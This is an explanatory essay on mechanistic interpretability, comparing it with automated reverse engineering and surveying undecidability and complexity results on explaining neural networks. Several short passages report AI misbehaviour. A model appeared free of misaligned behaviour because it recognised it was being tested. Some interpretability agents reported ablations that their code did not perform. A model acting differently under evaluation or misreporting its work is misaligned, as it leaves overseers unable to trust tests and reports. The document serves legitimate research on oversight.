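# Automated Reverse Engineering and Automated Science as Precedents for Explaining Neural Networks

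## What it would mean for a machine to explain an artifact completely

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out the internal computations of trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers can copy such a network, run it and measure its answers, but they cannot tell how it produces those answers by looking at its billions of numbers. Some researchers want a complete explanation, which would describe the network as parts with stated roles, account for its behavior on every input, and be easier to reason with than the network itself. Nobody has produced one for a large network. The work is far too slow to do by hand, so researchers partly hope that AI systems will do it.

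Machines have taken on comparable work before. They turn compiled programs back into readable code, recover the wiring of chips, find formulas behind tables of measurements, write mathematical proofs and predict the shapes of proteins. The relevance of these cases to neural networks depends on what the machines produced in each one, which was often not an explanation.

### Neural networks and compiled programs

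A neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple operation. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting activation becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. The weights are set by a training procedure, not written by people. The procedure starts from random values and adjusts them, over a huge number of examples, toward values that give better answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people therefore decide how a model learns but not what it learns. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Current language models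 are transformers, networks in which layers of ordinary neurons alternate with attention heads, units that carry information from one position in the text to another.

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many respond to several things with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore use a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents. The network usually represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. For Barez and colleagues, the pattern must accompany the property, and strengthening or suppressing the pattern should also change the network's behavior in the matching way. It is less clear whether people must be able to name the property. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, prefers to define features as whatever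 independent units the activations decompose into, because a definition in human terms would exclude features that humans do not understand.

One proposed reason why neurons have several meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having single neurons take part in several features. *The Story So Far*, an introduction for lay readers, gives a small example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons gain nothing this way because they form only three pairs, but a hundred neurons form 4,950. The patterns can interfere, however. If a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons fire and the pattern for bread appears as well, so the scheme works only while few features are active at a time. According to Barez and colleagues, superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models,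 partly because neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim produces a given behavior. In the best-known example, a language model given the text ABABA predicts B. Researchers traced this prediction to attention heads that search for an earlier A, working with other heads that attend to whatever came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that this leaves much of the path from input to output unexplained. A full account would also have to cover how the network recognizes ABABA as a repeating two-letter pattern, and how it gets from attending to an earlier B to predicting a new one.

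A compiled program, by contrast, starts as readable source code written by a programmer, such as `total = price * quantity`. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. The binary holds something like "fetch the number at this memory location, multiply it by the number at that one, store the product at a third." The names and comments are usually gone. Security practitioners often have to assess binaries, sometimes without the source code (Virginia Tech, 2023). Reverse engineering means working back from a binary to an understanding of the program. A decompiler helps by turning the binary back into readable source code.

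Mechanistic interpretability took its definition from reverse engineering. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in a series by researchers at OpenAI, compared understanding a network to reverse engineering a large binary, with weights corresponding to compiled instructions. Later that year the Transformer Circuits Thread, a successor series at Anthropic, described the field as an attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations as a programmer might turn a complicated binary into source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify this as the first explicit definition of the term. Chris Olah had coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from the dominant method at the time, which highlighted the pixels that most influence an image classifier. Many papers now use the term more loosely, for any inspection of a model's internals.

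Olah, who later worked the comparison out row by row, supports it by pointing out that the space of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Nobody can therefore learn what the network does by going through its inputs. A programmer with a binary has the same problem but can study the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. The weights of a network are also a finite description. Olah adds that we should expect explaining a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. If that is right, the difficulty machines have had with programs is something like a lower bound on the difficulty of explaining networks.

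### The dispute over full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue full understanding at all. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the aim for two reasons. First, some hypotheses about a model are very hard to tell apart from outside, such as whether it is scheming (hiding its own aims behind good behavior). Looking inside exposes many wrong assumptions at once, as a debugger does for a programmer who has relied on print statements. Second, advanced AI will probably look quite different from present models, and a safety method is more likely to carry over, or at least to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

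Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. One test replaces a network's real activations with activations simulated from the written explanations of its features, and checks whether performance drops. Another checks whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behavior. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones, on which they have made some progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks out the indirect object of a sentence, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Their explanation left out the layers of ordinary neurons. Gao's team now explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is harder to judge because the team trained its networks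 specially to be interpretable. Gao also grants that full understanding may be impossible.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the same aim in 2025. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including the team's own. It also says that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviors that now matter, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complex environments. The team now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tests on current models that stand in for what researchers will need to do with future ones.

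In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that two cases weighed heavily in the change. In one, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, and the model appeared to show none because it had become much better at noticing that it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user. They subtracted this difference while the model ran, and could then go back to testing it. Nanda judged that years of work toward near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this fix.

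The other case was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each number will match one feature. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on the technique, and for the first half of the year they improved its scores without learning much about whether it was useful. Trials on concrete tasks then showed that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but worse than far simpler tools when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

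Both cases are evidence for targeted analysis, which tries to answer one question about an artifact (the program, chip or network under study) and leaves the rest unexamined. They are weaker evidence about exhaustive analysis, which aims to cover every part or every behavior. They show that early products of exhaustive analysis did worse on particular jobs than tools that needed fewer resources, but a completed analysis could still be worth the effort.

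AI labor might make a complete explanation feasible. One reader who replied to Gao suggested counting a line of research as promising if it could produce results within ten years, perhaps with a great deal of AI labor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and says that using models to interpret their predecessors is probably the only way to make systems with trillions of weights completely transparent. The standard procedure for explaining features, which Barez and colleagues describe, already needs little human help. One AI model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and describes what the feature responds to. Another model uses only that description to predict the feature's activations on new texts, and the description is scored by how well the predictions match the real activations.

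But according to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on AI agents that carry out such research, the bottleneck shifted in 2025 from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Some agents reported that they had switched off parts of a network to test whether those parts mattered, but their code showed that they had not.

### Reproducing, predicting, proving and explaining

Four achievements are easy to confuse when judging such work, and a very small program can illustrate the differences. Suppose somebody finds a binary that takes four numbers and compares those in positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 3. After each comparison, it swaps the two numbers if the larger one is in the earlier position.

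The program is easy to reproduce by copying its file. A different program that repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number would also reproduce its behavior, but through entirely different steps. Neither method requires knowing how the original works. The same is true of a neural network, which anyone with access to its weights can copy in minutes.

Predicting the program's behavior does not require opening the file either. After a few dozen trials, an observer will notice that the numbers always come out in ascending order and will predict the next trial correctly. But the prediction could fail on inputs that nobody tried. If each number takes 32 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a version of the program that misbehaved only when the first number was 7,301,886 would pass almost any set of random trials. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that behavioral tests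 can confirm that a language model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

A proof closes that gap, provided that there is a specification, an exact statement of what the artifact is supposed to do. Here the specification is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. It needs both conditions, because a program that always returned 1, 2, 3, 4 would satisfy the second. A fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones, by a classical theorem called the zero-one principle. There are sixteen such lists for four positions, and a machine can run the program on all of them in an instant. This check proves the program correct on all 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs, but it doesn't show why the steps come in that order.

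An explanation gives the reason the program works. The first two steps put each pair in order. The third compares the smaller members of the two pairs and puts the smallest number in position 1. The fourth compares the larger members and puts the largest number in position 4. Only the middle two can still be out of order, and the last step sorts them. This account is longer than the program but easier to reason with, because we can use it to answer questions that the other three achievements leave open. For example, if the last step were deleted, the ends would still be right, but the list 1, 3, 2, 4 would come out unsorted.

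An explanation can also read well but be wrong. "It finds the smallest number, then the next smallest" correctly predicts every output of this program but describes a different program. The explanation is not faithful, meaning that it does not match how the artifact computes its outputs, and comparing outputs cannot reveal the error.

### Three questions for each precedent

For any precedent, we should first ask whether it had an automatic check, meaning a test that a machine can run without human judgment to tell whether a proposed explanation or reconstruction is right. With such a check, a machine can make a million attempts and keep the one that passes, but otherwise people have to judge each attempt, and the reviewing takes up the labor that automation saved. We should also ask what passing the check establishes. The sixteen lists establish that the program sorts, but the unfaithful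 account of it would also pass.

It also matters how much of the artifact the work covered, both in parts and in inputs. A reverse engineer who finds the one faulty function in a large program may have done everything the job required while leaving nearly all of the program unread. Such a success supports the case for targeted analysis, but it is weak evidence about the chances of a complete explanation, which has to include the parts that nobody had a reason to look at.

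The last question is whether the result is easier to understand than the original, which is what automatic checks measure worst. Replacing every name in a program's source code with a meaningless label such as v1 or v2 doesn't change the program's behavior, so it still passes every test of that behavior, but a human reader loses much of what made the code intelligible.

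## Theory: whether undecidability rules out complete explanation

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem about which questions algorithms can answer is correct, but it implies much less about neural networks than some critics suggest. They cite it as their main evidence that a complete explanation of a large network is mathematically impossible. If they are right that it is impossible, AI labor cannot help, because the limit would apply to machines as well as people.

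### Rice's theorem

The theorem builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm does this correctly in every case. If one did, we could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program p and works out whether p would halt when given its own text. D then runs forever if p would halt, and halts if p would run forever. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians call a problem undecidable when no algorithm solves every case of it.

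Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an exact statement. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φₑ for the function that program e computes, which is undefined on any input where the program never stops. A property is a set P of program numbers. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is extensional if it depends only on the function computed:

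if φₘ = φₙ, then m is in P exactly when n is in P

By Rice's theorem, every nontrivial extensional property of programs is undecidable. "Sorts every list correctly" is such a property, but "has more than 100 instructions" is not extensional, because a long program and a short one can compute the same function.

The proof shows that a checker for any such property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program sorts. To find out whether program a halts on input i, we write a new program t that takes a list, runs a on i, throws away the result, and then sorts the list. This program sorts correctly if a halts on i, and never returns anything if a runs forever. Checking whether t sorts would therefore determine whether a halts on i. No algorithm can do that for every a and i, so the checker cannot exist. For another property, we replace sorting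 with a function that has it, provided that programs that never return anything lack the property. If they have it, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

### From the theorem to neural networks

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this construction to AI safety. Their hypothetical program runs an arbitrary program and harms humans once that program halts, so anyone who could always tell whether a program will do harm could solve the halting problem. Others have applied Rice's theorem to mechanistic interpretability, arguing that no amount of feature extraction or circuit tracing can guarantee a full account of what a model will do. This argument makes three problematic assumptions: that a complete explanation would settle every question about a network's behavior, that Rice's theorem makes such questions unanswerable, and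 that large networks are as general as the programs the theorem covers.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it leaves open how much we can know about any particular one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved much larger programs correct. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that restricting the class of programs doesn't help with a superintelligence, because it must be able to run any program. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

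Some individual programs resist analysis. A program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics will run forever if those axioms are consistent, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves. Small programs can also be hard to analyze. Alfonseca and colleagues cite about 40 Turing machines (idealized minimal computers) with only five states that people believed would never halt but could not prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration determined whether each five-state machine halts, with a proof verified by the proof checker Coq. The collaboration did not need a general procedure for deciding whether programs halt, because it had only a finite list of cases to resolve.

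Rice's theorem also concerns what a program computes, not how. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) uses this distinction to argue against Alfonseca and colleagues. Two machines could always give the same answers, even though one of them first writes a secret into its memory and then erases it. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so only the other machine is contained. Fox concludes that containment is not an extensional property and that Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to it. Fox argues similarly that morality is not extensional, because a self-driving bus that reaches the right decision too late has not acted well.

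However, Fox shows only that Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable, and suspects that it is not. Questions about a system's internals can also be undecidable. For example, in a sufficiently general model of a neural circuit, no algorithm can always tell whether any input will ever activate a given node. Interpretability researchers ask how a network computes, but a complete explanation must also cover its behavior on every input, so they cannot avoid extensional questions altogether.

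### Finitely many cases

Real networks are less general than the programs Rice's theorem covers. A language model stores each number in a fixed number of bits and accepts a text of limited length. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a bounded amount of arithmetic. Any yes-or-no question about these predictions is decidable, because a machine could run the model on every input and check the outputs.

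This fact is useless in practice. Take a model with 50,000 possible tokens and room for 1,000 of them. The number of full-length inputs is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

A computer that had tested a billion billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶ of them, far fewer than the number of possible texts a current model can accept. Even a complete table of inputs and outputs would only let us predict the network's outputs, not explain them.

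For a fixed network of this kind, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Even finding a smallest circuit behind a behavior is NP-hard in many versions of the problem, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in the worst case.

### Where undecidability returns

Undecidability returns if a network has unlimited memory. Dantsin and Wolpert proved a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step. The networks in their model store exact fractions in an unlimited supply of registers. They can simulate any program, partly because the digits of an exact fraction can hold a message of any length. A real recurrent network rounds its numbers, so it has only finitely many states.

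AI agents are a more practical case, because they run a language model in a loop with a computer. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that uses the computer to run a program p on the user's input and, if p halts, to run a dangerous program q. The agent is unsafe on exactly those inputs where p halts, so no algorithm can predict its safety for every choice of p. With limits on context length, stored values and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

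But we can describe this agent's policy completely in one sentence. Someone who reads it will know why the agent takes each step, but may still be unable to tell whether the agent will reach the dangerous step. That difficulty comes from p, not from the model's weights. A faithful explanation can therefore exist even when questions about behavior can't be answered, contrary to what the argument from Rice's theorem assumes.

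One proposed remedy is to build only systems that provably halt. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model always meets a given standard. It would therefore assemble models from components with proven properties and add a step counter to force any agent loop to stop. If a second program can judge outputs, the system can run it on each answer and replace any that fails with a harmless one.

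But knowing that a program always halts is not enough to decide whether it is safe. For example, a program could take an input n, run another program a for n steps, and output "harm" if a has halted by then and "safe" otherwise. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs "harm" means solving the halting problem for a. The proposal therefore also needs a limit on input length, which Melo and colleagues include in their main example. Their output filter is still of limited use for explanation, because it works on any model that halts, whatever happens inside, and so could guarantee good outputs without anybody understanding the model.

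Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that limits of this sort make systems decidable only one at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can certify every statement that is true of all finite structures, whatever their size. This matters for an AI that keeps rewriting itself, because a certificate for one version may not cover the next. It doesn't prevent anyone from explaining a network whose weights stay fixed.

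### Reverse engineering as the ability to make small repairs

The undecidability result closest to interpretability comes from neuroscience. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, start from the idea that whoever understands a system can fix it. They model the system as a network of nodes, each of which stores a symbol. At every time step, a node updates its symbol based on its current one, those of the nodes that feed into it and possibly part of the input. An intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step.

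An agent that claims to have reverse engineered the system must summarize it as a program at most M bits long. Given a class of desired behaviors, this program must return the smallest set of interventions that gives the system a behavior in the class, or report that no set of L or fewer interventions works. The program may test up to Q sets of interventions on the system. The length limit stops the agent from storing the answer to every possible request, and requiring the smallest set stops it from replacing the whole system with a new one.

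Gurushankar and Grover prove that no algorithm can produce such summaries for every system, even if it has the full description of each system and M is unlimited. The proof considers only requests for which the right answer is "no interventions". That answer is correct exactly when the system already behaves as desired, so an agent that always got it right would decide an extensional property, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. The difficulty thus comes from determining what the system does now, not from compressing the description or finding a repair. Their proof assumes that nodes can store infinitely many different symbols, such as all fractions. Gurushankar and Grover acknowledge that the task is decidable with finitely many symbols.

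They also solve the task for a few toy systems. In one, a message travels along the diagonal of an N × N grid of nodes, and the request is to redirect it to another node, in row i and column j. The smallest repair is a straight path of |i − j| nodes from the diagonal, so node (7, 4) needs three interventions. The summary needs to store little more than the two coordinates, so its length grows only logarithmically with N.

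Another example is the network that computes the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies. Its connections branch in a regular pattern, so one node can affect 1, 2, 4, 8 or more outputs, depending on its layer. To find one node to intervene on to change a given group of eight outputs, the summary program starts at any of them, steps back three layers, and tests once whether the node it reaches works, because if that node doesn't, no other single node will.

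People designed these systems, and their regularity makes a short summary possible. A trained network may lack that regularity. The definition also fits brains better than artificial networks. Each intervention in a brain may require surgery, whereas Gurushankar and Grover see no natural reason to minimize the number of edits to an artificial network.

### Shortest descriptions

We might instead look for the shortest description of a network. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and no algorithm can compute this length for arbitrary data. If one could, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program might be only ten thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print.

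As a result, there is no general way to confirm that a description is the shortest. Researchers can still find short descriptions, and each sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Whether a short description exists depends on the data. There are too few shorter programs to describe every string, so fewer than one string in 500 of any given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Training gives a network's weights some structure, but we can't work out how much from the theory.

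The shortest description might not be an explanation anyway. Suppose somebody trains a small network on computer-generated arithmetic problems, with a fixed random seed. The training script reproduces the weights exactly and may be far shorter than they are, but it doesn't show how the network does arithmetic.

### Predicting a system without running it

Another objection is that large AI systems are computationally irreducible, Stephen Wolfram's term for systems whose behavior nobody can predict faster than by running them step by step. This has some force for exact predictions, since by the time hierarchy theorem some computations have no substantially faster substitute. But nobody has shown that all of a trained network's computation is like this, and much of what we want to know is less exact. For example, we can predict that a chess program much stronger than we are will beat us, even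 though we can't predict its moves.

Critics reply that such rough predictions rest on assumptions that may fail when an AI system meets conditions nobody anticipated. This is a serious worry about any partial explanation, but it is a matter of degree, as in other sciences, and researchers have to settle it by experiment. Irreducibility would also be less of a problem than it seems, because a complete explanation has to be easier to reason with than the network but doesn't have to run faster.

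### Analysis that may answer "don't know"

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives a correct yes or no, but it allows one that sometimes returns "don't know" and is right whenever it does give a yes or no. Programmers have worked within this limit for decades by using such checkers. One way to build them is abstract interpretation, in which the tool follows the program's steps using descriptions of the values instead of the values themselves.

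A simple version tracks only whether each number is positive, negative, zero or unknown. Suppose a program takes a positive whole number x and computes:

y = x × x
z = y + 1
w = 10 / z

A positive number times a positive number is positive, so y is positive. Adding 1 keeps it positive, so z is never zero. These few steps show that the division is safe for infinitely many inputs.

If the second line is changed to z = y − x + 1, the tool marks z as unknown, because a positive number minus a positive number can have any sign. It then warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is false, because x × x is never smaller than x when x is a positive whole number, so z is at least 1. A tool that also tracked how y relates to x could avoid this mistake but would need more computation. By Rice's theorem, though, every tool that always finishes and never wrongly declares a program safe will raise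 false alarms about some programs.

An account of a neural network could take the same form. It would be incomplete, but it would give guarantees for some behaviors and explicitly mark the rest as "unknown."

AI models can guess where such tools return no answer, but their guesses aren't guaranteed to be correct. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested whether language models could predict if programs from a software verification competition would terminate. The best reasoning models were nearly as accurate as specialized analyzers. They were much worse at constructing valid proofs, and their performance fell as the programs got longer.

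## Theory: how hard it is to find and check explanations of finite networks

Explaining a network with finitely many inputs is hard because of the amount of computation required, not because of Rice's theorem. For many natural definitions of a good circuit, theorists have proved that this computation grows impractically fast with the network's size in the worst case. But these proofs concern the hardest networks and the smallest possible circuits, and a useful explanation may not involve either.

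### Hard problems and approximate answers

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Checking one combination of settings is quick, but a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations.

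A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nearly all theorists believe no such algorithm exists. For some NP-hard problems, fast algorithms can still guarantee an answer close to the best one. A problem is inapproximable if fast algorithms cannot guarantee even that.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used these ideas to compare kinds of models. One problem they studied was finding the smallest number of input features we must change to change a model's answer. A fast algorithm solves this problem for decision trees, but it is NP-complete for neural networks.

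### Which circuits are hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the inside of a network. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of ordinary neurons and also form part of every transformer. Their basic query asks for a sufficient circuit. Given a network M, an input x and a number u, the task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the network's answer when all other neurons are removed:

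C(x) = M(x)

In the local version, the equation has to hold only for known inputs. This problem is NP-complete, and we can check a proposed circuit by running it on those inputs. The global version, where the equation has to hold for every possible input, is in a class believed to be harder than NP, because checking a proposed circuit also means ruling out disagreement on untried inputs.

Other queries ask for a small set of neurons that change the network's answer when we remove them, fix them at a chosen value, or replace their activations with those from another input. Another asks for a small set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit. Adolfi and colleagues proved that all of these are NP-hard. Finding the smallest such set is also inapproximable in all five senses they considered, even if an algorithm may miss the smallest size by a fixed number of neurons or may sometimes be wrong.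 The difficulty remains when the network's depth is limited.

Some weaker queries are tractable. A machine can quickly find every neuron that responds strongly to all inputs on one list and weakly to all inputs on another. It can also find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable. Suppose we line up the neurons and remove them from the front. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons, but the resulting circuit may contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful.

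A popular automated method goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on the network's behavior. The method runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues think it is unlikely to solve the hard queries and is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why some published circuits matched the network on test inputs but failed on other inputs.

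Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, studied whether explaining a decision by naming the input features behind it becomes easier when the explanation must hold only for realistic inputs. An explanation of an image classifier, for example, could then ignore random static. In their setup, a second model labels inputs as realistic or unrealistic. For neural networks, the problem stays in the same complexity class. One reason it cannot become easier in the worst case is that the second model might accept every input, which gives back the original problem.

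For simpler models, the restriction to realistic inputs can make explanations harder to find. Finding the smallest change that alters a decision tree's answer becomes NP-complete if a neural network is used to classify which changed inputs are realistic. These results do not cover circuits. We could avoid the difficulty by using a short list of realistic inputs, but the explanation would then hold only for that list.

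### One network with several exact circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network that is small enough to examine completely. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines six nodes using XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

v₁ = x₂  
v₂ = v₃ = x₁  
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂  
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0  
output = v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆ = x₂

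Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂.

If we count removed nodes as 0, the circuit {v₁} gives the right output on all four inputs. So does {v₂, v₄}, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The first circuit describes a network that copies its second input without using the first. The second describes one that computes whether the two inputs differ, then combines the result with the first input to recover the second input. We cannot decide between these explanations by comparing outputs. Of the 64 possible subsets of nodes, 16 are exact circuits.

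Preferring small circuits narrows the choice, but "small" has at least four meanings:

- A circuit is **quasi-minimal** if removing some single node breaks it. The whole network qualifies because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing.
- It is **locally minimal** if removing any single node breaks it. This is true of {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but we can remove v₂ and v₃ together.
- It is **subset-minimal** if no smaller circuit inside it works. This is true of {v₂, v₄}, since v₂ alone gives x₁ and v₄ alone gives x₁ ⊕ x₂.
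- It is **cardinally minimal** if no exact circuit anywhere in the network has fewer nodes. Only {v₁} qualifies.

Removing nodes one at a time can leave a circuit much larger than the smallest one. If we start with the whole network, we can remove v₆, but removing any one of the remaining five nodes then changes the output. The procedure stops there, although one node would be enough.

Even the smallest circuit does not fully explain the network. If we delete v₁ from the full network, the output is always 0, although the circuit {v₂, v₄} does not include v₁. If we delete v₂, the output becomes x₁ ⊕ x₂, although the circuit {v₁} does not include v₂. We can predict both results from an account of all six nodes. We can say either that v₁ supplies the answer while the other nodes cancel, or that v₁, the pair v₂ and v₄, and the pair v₃ and v₅ each supply x₂, and the three copies combine to give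 x₂. These descriptions group the same sum differently and give the same result for every deletion.

### Certifying a circuit over a region

For real networks, Hadad and colleagues check circuits with a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output satisfies some condition for all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. The verifier calculates upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value over the region. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

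Verifiers normally examine one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the proposed circuit into a single network with a shared input. They ask whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance within a given region of inputs. Their search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. They compared this method with the usual approach, which tests each removal only on sample images. In the comparison, the regions consisted of slightly altered versions of those images.

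| Network's task | Components | Search time with samples | Sample-based circuits that held over the region | Search time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Recognizing digits | 31 neurons | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Recognizing objects in photos | 72 filters | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

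(A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image.)

The circuits found with proofs all held over their regions and were only slightly larger than those found by sampling, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13 for digits. This shows that a machine can check much more than a sample of inputs, and that most of the circuits found by sampling would have failed the stricter check.

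However, the regions were tiny. In the digit experiment, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 29 of the network's 31 neurons. Verifiers can now handle some networks with a million parameters but still have difficulty with transformers. A certificate also establishes only which components are enough to reproduce the output. People or other methods still have to work out what those components do.

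### How many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the field's tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits, tried every possible circuit, and found 85 that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. For each of these 85, they counted the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

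They also tried starting from an algorithm and searching the network for neurons that behave like its variables, including when someone alters their values. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different placements. Larger networks allowed more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

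This is a serious problem for automation because a machine that searches for any explanation that passes these tests will find one, but that explanation may not be faithful. Some of the ambiguity arises because the tests let an explanation ignore most of the network, as {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} do. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever they leave out. Nobody has shown that these requirements would leave only one explanation.

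It is also debatable whether there has to be only one explanation of a network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or change a network's behavior can use any explanation that allows this. Someone who wants to know whether a model is hiding its aims has more reason to care which algorithm it runs.

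*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two models share an explanation without having to choose one. The method makes variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task, then compares the models' internal activations, allowing for linear transformations. If variants of one model resemble each other no more than they resemble the other model, the score is near 1, which suggests that both models use the same algorithm.

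Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers built to recognize whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 implementations of each. Scores were high between models with the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

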